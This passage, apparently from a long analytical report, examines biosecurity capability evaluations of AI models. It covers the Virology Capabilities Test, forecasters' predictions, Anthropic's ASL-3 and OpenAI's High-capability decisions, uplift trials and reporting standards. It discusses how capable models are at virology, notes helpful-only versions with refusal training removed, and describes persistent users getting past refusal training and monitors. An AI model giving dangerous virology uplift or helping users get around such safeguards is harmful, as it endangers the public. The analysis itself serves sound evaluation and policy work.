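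WMDP has remained more useful for its second purpose, testing unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it to compare a new method with RMU, the successor to CUT. One of the models tested is Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues altered in 2024. Small models like this can still score both higher and lower on the test.

Because both sets are public, their questions can leak into training data, and a model may then give a memorised answer without any other knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues raised a related concern about their sources, since many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data. A model that learned a fact from one of those papers does have that knowledge, even if it can't apply it.

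Leaked answers raise scores, so they make a high score even harder to interpret but leave a low score just as reassuring. Li and colleagues suggested writing questions from papers published after a model's training ended, but this works only until a newer model is trained. Laurent and colleagues chose obscure database entries that a model was unlikely to have memorised, but they also published their questions. A company could check for leaks by comparing a model's score on the public questions with its score on equally difficult private ones. For WMDP, the 122 withheld questions could serve that purpose, though the gap would have to be around ten points to confidently rule out chance.

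## The Virology Capabilities Test

LAB-Bench's troubleshooting questions used written procedures with planted errors. SecureBio wanted a test closer to the help a virologist gets from an experienced colleague when cells look wrong under the microscope, or when an experiment has failed for the third time and the virologist wants to know what happened and what to try next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a post that announced the first results in April 2025, argues that exam-style questions miss this kind of help, which depends on interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, and on tacit knowledge that researchers pick up in lab meetings and corridor conversations.

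SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how good a model's advice is in these situations. The test does not measure whether anyone has the manual skill to carry out the advice.

### Questions that a web search could not answer

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Many joined after talking to the team at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting, since the project was hard to explain in an unsolicited email. In its information sheet for question writers, SecureBio offered payment for each question and a $200 bonus for referring a specialist who wrote at least five questions good enough to keep. Writers could not use language models for drafting, partly because that might have exposed the questions to the models under test.

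Sixty-eight experts submitted over 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question double-blind. Finally, people without expertise in virology tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped the questions they got right. The final test had 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

The last filter partly addresses the objection that Gryphon's questioning of Claude had not been compared with using a search engine. If a model does well on the remaining questions, it can provide information that a non-expert did not find online. But someone who gives up on a question in one sitting might still find the answer if they had a month to search.

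SecureBio focused on dual-use virology methods, which could serve both beneficial and harmful work, and on closely related methods. It left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. All the methods in the test are standard ones that researchers use daily for legitimate purposes.

The test therefore doesn't cover the material that matters most for an attack. SecureBio argued that the ability to troubleshoot applies equally well to harmless and worrying methods, and results from its later test support this. That test has a similar format but covers only pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. In April 2026, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it, compared with 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The questions differ, so the scores don't show which subject the model knows better, but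 its competence clearly extended to more sensitive work.

The information sheet included a promise to keep the questions away from AI developers, but companies' safety teams can now run the test themselves.

### All or nothing

Each question describes a situation and lists between four and ten statements. The test-taker has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and there is no partial credit. A kitchen version might look like this:

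> A loaf doubled in size before baking and then sank in the oven. The photograph shows a flat top and large, uneven holes. Which statements are correct?
>
> A. The dough probably rose for too long.
> B. The yeast was probably dead.
> C. Putting the dough in the oven sooner would probably help.
> D. A longer rise would probably help.
> E. Too much water in the dough could have contributed.

The answer is A, C and E. A baker who chooses A and C but rejects E scores zero, as does one who says the yeast was dead.

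Someone who guesses has a one in two chance of being right about each statement, so the chance of getting all five right in this question is 1 in 32. The chance is 1 in 16 with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten. Guessing therefore adds very little to a score, whereas on WMDP it scores 25% on average. Tricks such as picking the longest option are also less useful when the test-taker doesn't know how many statements are correct.

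### Virologists in their own specialties

For the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they said they knew best and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. None had helped write or review the questions they answered, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary co-written by Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the test with SecureBio.

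OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. These scores can't be compared directly with the virologists' scores, because the models answered the whole test and each virologist answered a different part of it. SecureBio therefore also compared each virologist with the models on the same questions. In that comparison, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 81%, and Claude outperformed 75%.

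With 322 questions, the 95% interval around o3's score runs from about 38% to 49%, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain its lead over the experts. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), which tested 27 models, used only the text questions and still found o3 performing twice as well as the experts, so the lead didn't depend on skill with images. The best score on those text questions had risen more than fourfold in about three years.

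Matching the questions to people's specialties helped the virologists who set the baseline, since most would presumably have done worse outside their own field. But they were also at a disadvantage, because they worked alone on problems from other people's laboratories and could not look at the cells again or ask a colleague.

### Why the virologists scored so low

Specialists failed almost four in five questions, even though they chose the subjects themselves. This is partly because an answer counts as correct only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting all *n* statements right is *p*ⁿ. The table shows the values of *p* implied by the two scores.

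| Statements in the question | Accuracy per statement behind a score of 22.1% | Accuracy per statement behind a score of 43.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 81% |
| 7 | 81% | 89% |
| 10 | 86% | 92% |

A virologist who judges 80% of statements correctly will fail most seven-statement questions, because a single error makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judges 90% correctly will score about twice as high on the same questions. The 22.1% score therefore greatly understates the virologists' competence, and o3's lead over them was real but smaller than the scores suggest.

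The choice of questions also lowered the scores, because SecureBio asked for difficult questions and then removed the ones that a web search could answer. People may also be poor judges of their own specialties. Looking back on the team's research in July 2026, Donoughe wrote that when scientists are studied carefully, they tend to overestimate their own abilities.

SecureBio's explanation was that models reproduce the expert consensus better than individual experts do. Each reference answer records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve a problem. A model has learned from the papers, patents and forum posts of many specialists, so its answer may resemble a poll of them. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's post compared this to doctoral research, where a researcher shows pictures of an experiment to several colleagues before deciding what to do.

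A simple calculation shows that this could produce a gap of the right size. Suppose each virologist judges a statement correctly 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and a group decides by majority vote.

| | One virologist | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement right | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| All seven statements right | 21% | 46% | 66% |

On these assumptions, o3 did about as well as three ordinary virologists would by voting. It could have done this without any insight that they lacked. Real virologists' mistakes overlap, because they read the same papers and train in one another's laboratories, so a real vote would help less than the assumptions imply.

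### When the answer key may be wrong

If specialists disagree with the consensus this often, the consensus may be weak. A few virologists editing a question together could settle on an answer that others in the field would dispute with good reason, as some bakers might dispute the statement about water. Donoughe added that scientists overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial, which strengthens this worry.

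With this scoring, small errors in the answer key lower scores substantially. If the key is right for 97% of the statements, it will have at least one error on about a fifth of the seven-statement questions, so even a perfect test-taker would score only about 81% on them.

But random errors in the answer key would not give models an advantage, because they would cost models points too. Errors could explain the models' lead only if models shared them and virologists did not. This could happen where the key follows published advice that differs from what works in the lab. A model that had learned the published advice would agree with the key, and a virologist who knew better would lose the point.

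Faulty questions would have to make up about half of the test to explain all of o3's lead over the virologists, 43.8% to 22.1%. This estimate assumes that the virologists were really as good as o3 and failed every faulty question, while o3 matched the key on those questions as often as on the rest. A share that large is hard to believe, because the questions came from people's own experiments and passed a double-blind review. A smaller share is quite possible, and it would mean that o3's true lead was smaller than the published one.

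SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. Checking those cases is sensible, but it can't find the mistakes that would inflate the models' lead, because the models agree with the key on those. Researchers could learn more from the virologists' wrong answers. If most of those who missed a question chose the same alternative, the key may be wrong, whereas scattered answers suggest that the virologists were wrong. For some harmless methods, researchers could also run the experiment to see which advice works.

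Consensus is still a reasonable standard for SecureBio's original purpose. A novice who asked an experienced colleague would get roughly the consensus view, including its mistakes, and the test measures whether a model can provide the same. Consensus is a worse standard for predicting whether an experiment will succeed.

The models learned from text and images, so the know-how behind these questions must have been recorded somewhere, even if no single virologist had read all of it and no web search turned it up quickly. SecureBio concluded that the models had pieced it together from scattered sources. Donoughe went further and inferred that experts' tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. That inference holds for know-how that someone can put into a question and an answer, but a written test can't measure the rest, so a high score is no evidence that the rest is unimportant.

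### An ability discovered after the fact

SecureBio also ran the test on older models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist, and AI Frontiers reports that it outperformed 67% of the virologists. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May, roughly matched the median. These results became public in April 2025, some 14 months after Gemini 1.5 Pro's release. When that model came out, OpenAI had just published its GPT-4 trial, and SecureBio had not yet hired the virologist who would help lead the work on the test.

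The exact date is a little uncertain because Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro during 2024, and SecureBio's post does not specify which version it tested. The original release may have been weaker. But SecureBio also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed the median by October 2024. Either way, models passed the median before the test was published, and before "reasoning" models such as o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

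Gryphon had relied on simulated earlier versions to show that models were improving. SecureBio could test real earlier models because companies still offered them, so its trend is much easier to trust. Running a new test on old models is a good way to establish when an ability appeared, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release those models.

The companies' 2023 policies depended on having the right test early enough, and the Virology Capabilities Test took most of a year to build. SecureBio's information sheet set the deadline for questions at 31 August, apparently in 2024, and the expected end of the project at 30 September. Even if SecureBio had met that schedule, it would have finished the test seven months after Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared.

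AI Frontiers argues that safeguards add a further delay. A company has to decide what its models should refuse, create training examples, build and test filters, and install them across its products, which can take months. The commentary therefore urges companies to build safeguards before scores become high. This is good advice, because a company that waits for a test result will already have the model on sale during both delays.

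Nobody recorded an AI-assisted attack during those 14 months. Perhaps a lack of troubleshooting advice was not what had stopped people, or perhaps nobody with bad intentions tried. Many people may also not have realised how good the models were. After the virologists finished, SecureBio asked some of them whether a model that matched their own performance would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but they all said they did not currently use language models in their work.

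### What forecasters had expected

Meanwhile, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had asked specialists when models would reach this level. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the institute's 2025 study. The participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

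In one question, survey participants predicted when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a higher bar than matching the median virologist. The median participant expected this after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how teams performed, and found that o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

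The forecasters may have underestimated the models, overestimated the virologists, or both. Forecasters who assumed that a team of specialists would get most of the questions right would naturally have expected models to need years to catch up.

Participants also estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% assuming a model matched the best team by early 2026.

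Although that condition has been met, these experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. They were imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, and models in such a world would probably have gained other dangerous abilities too. The fivefold increase includes the risk from that faster progress and those other abilities, so it doesn't measure the danger from good answers to virology questions alone. Experts who learned that models had already passed the test might also decide that passing it meant less than they had assumed.

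Another of the experts' answers suggests that the numbers are rough. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus in the laboratory. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% they gave for AI that could answer questions, even though making a virus is a far more alarming ability. The difference may mean nothing in a survey of 46 people, but 1.5% is clearly not a precise estimate.

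The forecasts about protective measures were more encouraging. In that scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, describes this as close to the baseline. The estimate comes from the same people who were wrong by at least five years about when AI would have the ability, though predicting the effect of a law is a different skill from predicting the progress of AI.

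### Scores in 2026

Models have continued to improve, though less dramatically than on older tests. TakeOverBench's page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks dangerous abilities, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, the model scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached about 61%.

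SecureBio reports a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.5's score, but that covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. As an estimate of how well the model does on virology problems in general, the score has a margin of about five points.

A score of 61% leaves room to tell models apart, so the test is not saturated in the usual sense. But once a model outperforms every virologist, its ranking against them can't improve, so the human comparison is saturated. Nobody knows how high a score is attainable if some of the answer key is wrong.

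The latest results come from two versions of the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a benchmark of 279 questions because the company used the second version, which SecureBio released on 24 July. That version has 107 text questions and 172 with images. It has six more text questions and 49 fewer image questions than the original, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten some as well as removing others. Reflection AI does not explain why the second version has fewer questions. SecureBio most likely wanted to prevent shortcuts, such as answering an image question without looking at the image.

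Reflection AI's results are important because Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The company tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on only the text questions. Beam scored 52% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, while virologists had averaged 21.1% on that part of the test. With 107 questions, the gap between Beam and GLM-5.2 could easily be chance, but both models beat the virologists by too much for chance to explain. People can now get expert-level answers to these questions without relying on a company that can monitor them or withdraw the model.

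Formatting could still distort scores in 2026. The instructions included an answer template with a dollar sign, which some models copied literally, and the marking software then treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected for this, but a tester who overlooked it would have reported that a capable model lacked the knowledge being tested.

### From good answers to a dangerous user

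A natural objection to these scores is that only someone who already knows a good deal of virology could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepted this, but replied that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced help. The reply is plausible, but the test doesn't show whether it is right, because the questions were written by experts who had already recognised what matters in a failed experiment and described it clearly.

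AI Frontiers treats the results as much stronger evidence. It argues that a few hundred people from leading virology programmes once had these skills, and that giving those skills to hundreds of millions of users raises the chance of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. This assumes that a user with a model is equivalent to a virologist, who can also do the laboratory work, notice when something looks wrong, and choose a sensible experiment. SecureBio was more careful and wrote that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se".

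A small trial by Reflection AI suggests that a model can score well on the test and still leave most novices unable to plan laboratory work. The company gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan work on a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, which had scored 50.5% on the text questions. Both models had scored more than twice as high as the virologists on the test, but when an expert marked the plans, 17 of the 20 scored zero.

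Refusals may have contributed to this, especially with Beam, which refused about two-thirds of high-risk requests in a separate test. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, against a group average of 6.6, so a model may help a few novices a lot while doing little for most. The trial had only 20 participants and no group that used the internet alone, so it can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift.

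AI Frontiers also criticised how companies were using expert baselines. By the spring of 2025, some had begun to set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, who certainly has the skills to cause harm, would score below them. This is another reason not to treat a score below the experts' as proof of safety, although a virologist who scores 22% can cause harm partly because of abilities the test doesn't measure.

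## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the first precautionary decisions

By the spring of 2025, models were outscoring virologists on SecureBio's test, and companies had to decide whether such results called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic was the first to decide, and on 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy reserves this level for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a biological weapon or one of similar destructive power. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2.

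In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and complete tasks by itself, as "High" in biology. It was the first OpenAI product in that class, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied the stronger safeguards without claiming to have shown that their models were dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

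### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a small trial. It hired participants through two outside firms and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

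| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

RAND's and OpenAI's earlier planning trials had found no statistically significant effect. Anthropic's groups were smaller than OpenAI's, but the difference between their scores was much larger, at 38 points out of 100, and chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Models had improved a great deal since 2023, and Anthropic's participants used a version that did not refuse, whereas RAND's teams had to work around refusals.

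Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough to stop the project. A plan that scored 63% therefore got many of the marked steps right but at least one essential thing wrong, so the score is not the plan's chance of working. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. Having fewer failures would matter to someone who had months to find and fix the remaining ones.

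Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out ASL-3.

The small groups support that caution. The card does not explain what the ± beside each score means. If it is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, the 95% interval around the ratio runs from about 1.7 to about 4. If it is the 95% margin of error on the average score, the interval is wider. In either case, the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

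The card also omits whether Anthropic assigned people to groups at random, and whether the markers knew which plans came from people who had access to a model. Both affect how reliable the comparison is, and disclosing them would not help an attacker.

### A threshold of 125%

Within weeks, Ho and Berg pointed out a problem with the upper mark. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the level that Anthropic said would add significant risk.

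Anthropic gave an alternative form of the upper mark, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. There are at least three ways to read it:

| Possible meaning of a raw uplift of 0.8 | Score needed if the control group gets 25% |
|---|---|
| The gain is 80% of the assisted group's score | 125% |
| The assisted group scores 80 points more than the control group | 105% |
| The assisted group scores 80% | 80% |

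Ho and Berg suggested the first reading, though they found the definition unnatural. It fits the numbers exactly, because if a group scores five times as much as the control group, four-fifths of its score is due to the model. But it makes the two forms of the mark identical, so it doesn't solve the puzzle.

A model could satisfy only the third reading, which has some support in Anthropic's previous card. A commenter on *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quoted that card as naming, in advance, an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of ASL-3 ability. With a control score of 25%, this would be a ratio of 3.2. Opus 4 scored 17 points short of 80%. However, "uplift" normally implies a comparison, and the third reading uses a score that is not compared with anything.

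Anthropic wrote that text-based trials are much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, but that it had adopted "a similar uplift threshold" to be conservative. The impossible fivefold figure may therefore have started as a statement about an attacker's chance of success. That chance can easily rise fivefold, for instance from 1% to 5%, but a rubric score of 25% can't because the maximum is 100%. Anthropic may also have set the figure before it knew the control group's score, since a fivefold rise is possible from any score up to 20%.

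Anthropic does not seem to have cleared this up. The card's list of revisions from July and September 2025 includes no change to the trial, and the company's September post repeats the results without the thresholds. Ho and Berg acknowledged that the scale might go above 100%, but the card does not give its range.

The puzzle barely affects the decision. The lower mark was reachable, at a score of 70%, and it was the one Anthropic needed to decide whether it could rule out the threshold. On the most natural reading, though, the upper mark was useless, because the trial could never have shown that a model was dangerous.

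### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, because it fails at something it would need to do to cross it. A rule-in test is meant to show that the model has crossed the threshold, and it requires consistent success on harder tasks, usually in a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

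The results for the two Claude 4 models were mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on weapons knowledge | At least as good as experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
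| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

None of Opus 4's low scores was both reliable and clearly about something essential. It fell well short on the weapons questions, but human experts had marked the 33 answers, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. The part of LAB-Bench where it did badly tests reading scientific figures, which an attacker could probably do without help. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and found that it still made critical errors, though they also thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process.

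High scores were also inconclusive. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on the first virology task, but Anthropic scored that task by the best of five attempts. The 72% score on the second task was the share of items the model got right at least once in five tries. If all items were equally hard, a success rate of about 22% per try would produce that score. Gryphon's questioning of Claude had the same weakness.

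Anthropic recognised the problem on another test, of creative biology, where Opus 4 averaged 45% but scored 81% when the company took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not check which answer was correct. Taking the best attempt is a poor way to show that a model has a capability, but it is still a good way to rule one out, because failing five times in a row is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than failing once.

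### Which mistake costs more

A company can err by applying strong safeguards to a harmless model or by releasing a dangerous model without them. Unnecessary safeguards cost money, use computing power, and sometimes block legitimate scientists, but the company can remove them later. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could contribute to an attack.

In a hypothetical case where the second mistake is 100 times as bad as the first, safeguards that work perfectly are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1% (1 in 101). If they prevent only half of the harm, the threshold is about 2%. Under either assumption, waiting until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous would be a serious error.

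This reasoning explains why "we can't rule it out" can be a good reason to act, but a rule based on it needs a probability threshold, because nobody can completely rule out that a model will help someone. Anthropic mentioned that it uses a probabilistic model to translate trial results into real-world uplift, but it did not state in the card what probability of danger it would accept.

### Room for improvement after the test

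Testers also need to leave a margin, because a model's usefulness can grow after its test and the next model may arrive before anyone has built a better test. *Activating ASL3 protections* says Anthropic's policy requires the higher level of protection even for a model below a threshold, unless Anthropic has determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it.

The planning trial shows how quickly a margin can shrink. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. About three months later, Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.53, only 0.27 below the mark of 2.8, and another improvement a third as large would have passed it.

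Anthropic had judged that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them then because it expected a future model to need them. For Opus 4, the safeguards included real-time filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related content in conversations, and more than 100 controls to protect the model from theft.

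A margin also depends on finding the model's best performance. Anthropic tested several versions of each Claude 4 model from different points in training and gave its decision-makers the highest score any version achieved. Some versions were "helpful-only", meaning that Anthropic had removed the training that makes a model refuse. On the first virology task, the final versions with safety training scored higher than the helpful-only versions, so testing only the helpful-only versions would have underestimated both models.

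Anthropic's decision about Sonnet 4 still required considerable judgment. The model scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's own rule calls for more evaluation. Participants in the planning trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. It relied on the low uplift in the trial and on Deloitte's view that the model was much like its predecessor, and it planned further tests that it did not expect to change the result. The conclusion was reasonable, but the evidence ruled out Sonnet 4 less clearly than the two models' different safety levels suggest.

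### OpenAI and the accumulation of small steps

OpenAI had given notice of its decision in June, when it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected this of some successors of o3, the model that had outperformed 94% of the virologists in SecureBio's comparison.

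ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. On unpublished questions about tacit knowledge, written with Gryphon, it beat the 80th-percentile scientist's score of 63% but did not beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. On SecureBio's virology questions, it scored no higher than its predecessors.

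That last result is weaker evidence of a standstill than it looks. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the virology test, on which the human average was 40%. Reed and colleagues noticed that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in that format, which might be close to the highest score any model could get. When SecureBio instead asked the models to pick every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format missed an improvement between two earlier models, and it may have missed another here.

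In SecureBio's own assessment, eight staff members judged ChatGPT agent to be about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those where finding and combining many sources helped. They gave it ten very hard questions that depended on a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. This result is only suggestive, because there were only ten questions and SecureBio had chosen them because o3 usually failed them.

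During that assessment, the product apparently changed, and ChatGPT agent began to answer after a few seconds of thought, without its usual long series of searches. It then scored below o3 on two sets of questions. Anyone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the new system was less capable. OpenAI warned that all its results were a "lower bound", since better prompts or longer runs might bring out more capability.

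Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it could save trained researchers days of work, and that graduate students and scientists from neighbouring fields would benefit most. Its mistakes could still delay a semi-experienced person by months and waste thousands of dollars. This resembles the pattern from 2023, when an unreliable model was most useful to people who could recognise a good answer.

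OpenAI based its decision mainly on the accumulation of small gains. It wrote that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that a series of minor improvements could push a model past that threshold. This reasoning sensibly corrects the common mistake of comparing each model only with its predecessor. A company that worries only about gains of at least ten points would overlook five successive gains of six points, which total 30. Anthropic called the same danger "frog-boiling".

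But the argument gives no reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High when o3 was not. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests, and that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift. If OpenAI could not rule out High capability for ChatGPT agent, it probably could not rule it out for o3 either. In OpenAI's defence, it had already put early versions of the new safeguards on o3, so the two systems' protections differed less than their labels suggest.

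The label still changed OpenAI's safety case, which AI Lab Watch observed rested for the first time on safeguards rather than on the model's lack of ability. On two sets of test requests, the model's training prevented 88% and 97% of harmful answers, and a separate monitor caught 84% on another set. A persistent user could still get past both safeguards, so OpenAI also planned to ban offending users. AI Lab Watch doubted that bans would work, since people can open new accounts.

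### The objection to acting without proof

The main objection to both decisions is that a company can restrict a product, and imply that it is extraordinarily powerful, without showing that it is dangerous. Such restrictions also deprive scientists of some useful help. OpenAI said in June that it would train its models to withhold step-by-step detail from the general public on sensitive but legitimate topics, including virology experiments and genetic engineering. Researchers who lose this help have no way to contest the danger, because nobody claims to have demonstrated it.

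OpenAI replied that it would not be acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for acting without definitive evidence of risk. Ho and Berg took a similar view of Anthropic's decision. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a weapon, but they thought the danger was plausible enough to largely justify ASL-3.

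The reply is convincing up to a point. Definitive evidence would have required an actual attack or a large laboratory trial, which takes many months. The companies had some evidence, including a planning trial in which people with assistance scored more than twice as high as those without it. The safeguards were also fairly narrow and could be removed, and Anthropic said it might relax them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

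A better objection is that companies may apply precaution inconsistently, because the discretion that lets them add safeguards without proof of danger also lets them withhold safeguards without proof of safety. Sonnet 4 and o3 each had results that could have supported a different decision. Precaution is a good policy, but outsiders can judge whether a company is following it only if the company explains in advance which results would change its decision.

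### What outsiders could check

The STREAM standard, published in August 2025, was designed to make this kind of judgment easier. It is a checklist of 28 items for companies to report about their chemical and biological benchmarks, including an example question, how they drew out the model's best performance, how human experts did, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. The checklist also covers how long the company had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant.

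That October, Reed and colleagues compared the spring reports on o3, Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the checklist. They chose these three because they were among the most detailed, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. All three had come out before the standard existed. At least two analysts independently judged most of the tests, and the companies had a chance to object.

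| Report | Best-reported test: items at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each item across all three reports and found that 16 of 23 items were at least partly met, eight of them fully. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the remaining seven items. None included an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

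The last omission matters most for a precautionary decision. Anthropic published a threshold for nearly every test but did not explain how the results combined. Sonnet 3.7 had also passed the mark on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2, so passing that mark was evidently not enough, and a reader can't work out what would have been. Reed and colleagues suggested that companies publish, before testing, an indicative set of results that would change their assessment, and revise it openly as they learn more. They did not ask for a rigid formula, which would be premature.

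The checklist also misses some of the most important evidence. Its first version covers only benchmarks, so it does not apply to Anthropic's planning trial or to either company's expert questioning. Developers also had few trials to report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was 18 months old by then. Ho and Berg noted that outsiders could not tell how a comparable OpenAI model would have done in Anthropic's trial.

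Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. Ho and Berg could find the 125% problem only because Anthropic had published its thresholds. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given a clear threshold for any individual test, so outsiders could not check whether their thresholds made sense.

### The thresholds in 2026

OpenAI soon took the same precaution with its next main model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5* system card, from August 2025, repeats the sentence about having no definitive evidence.

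Anthropic now uses separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. According to a summary by Anthropic (2026) dated 2 October, the company also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model, as having CB-1 capabilities. In May 2025, only the larger of its two new models had received the stronger safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic had described Claude Sonnet 5 as giving limited, though uncertain, uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

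Treating a threshold as reached is a decision about safeguards and does not require proof that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Once the safeguards are in place, companies have little reason to look for that proof. In May 2025 Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4, but the biology tests listed in a later Anthropic system card include a virology uplift trial for the next level, ASL-4, and no trial of acquisition planning.

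## ABC-Bench, a test of what AI agents can carry out

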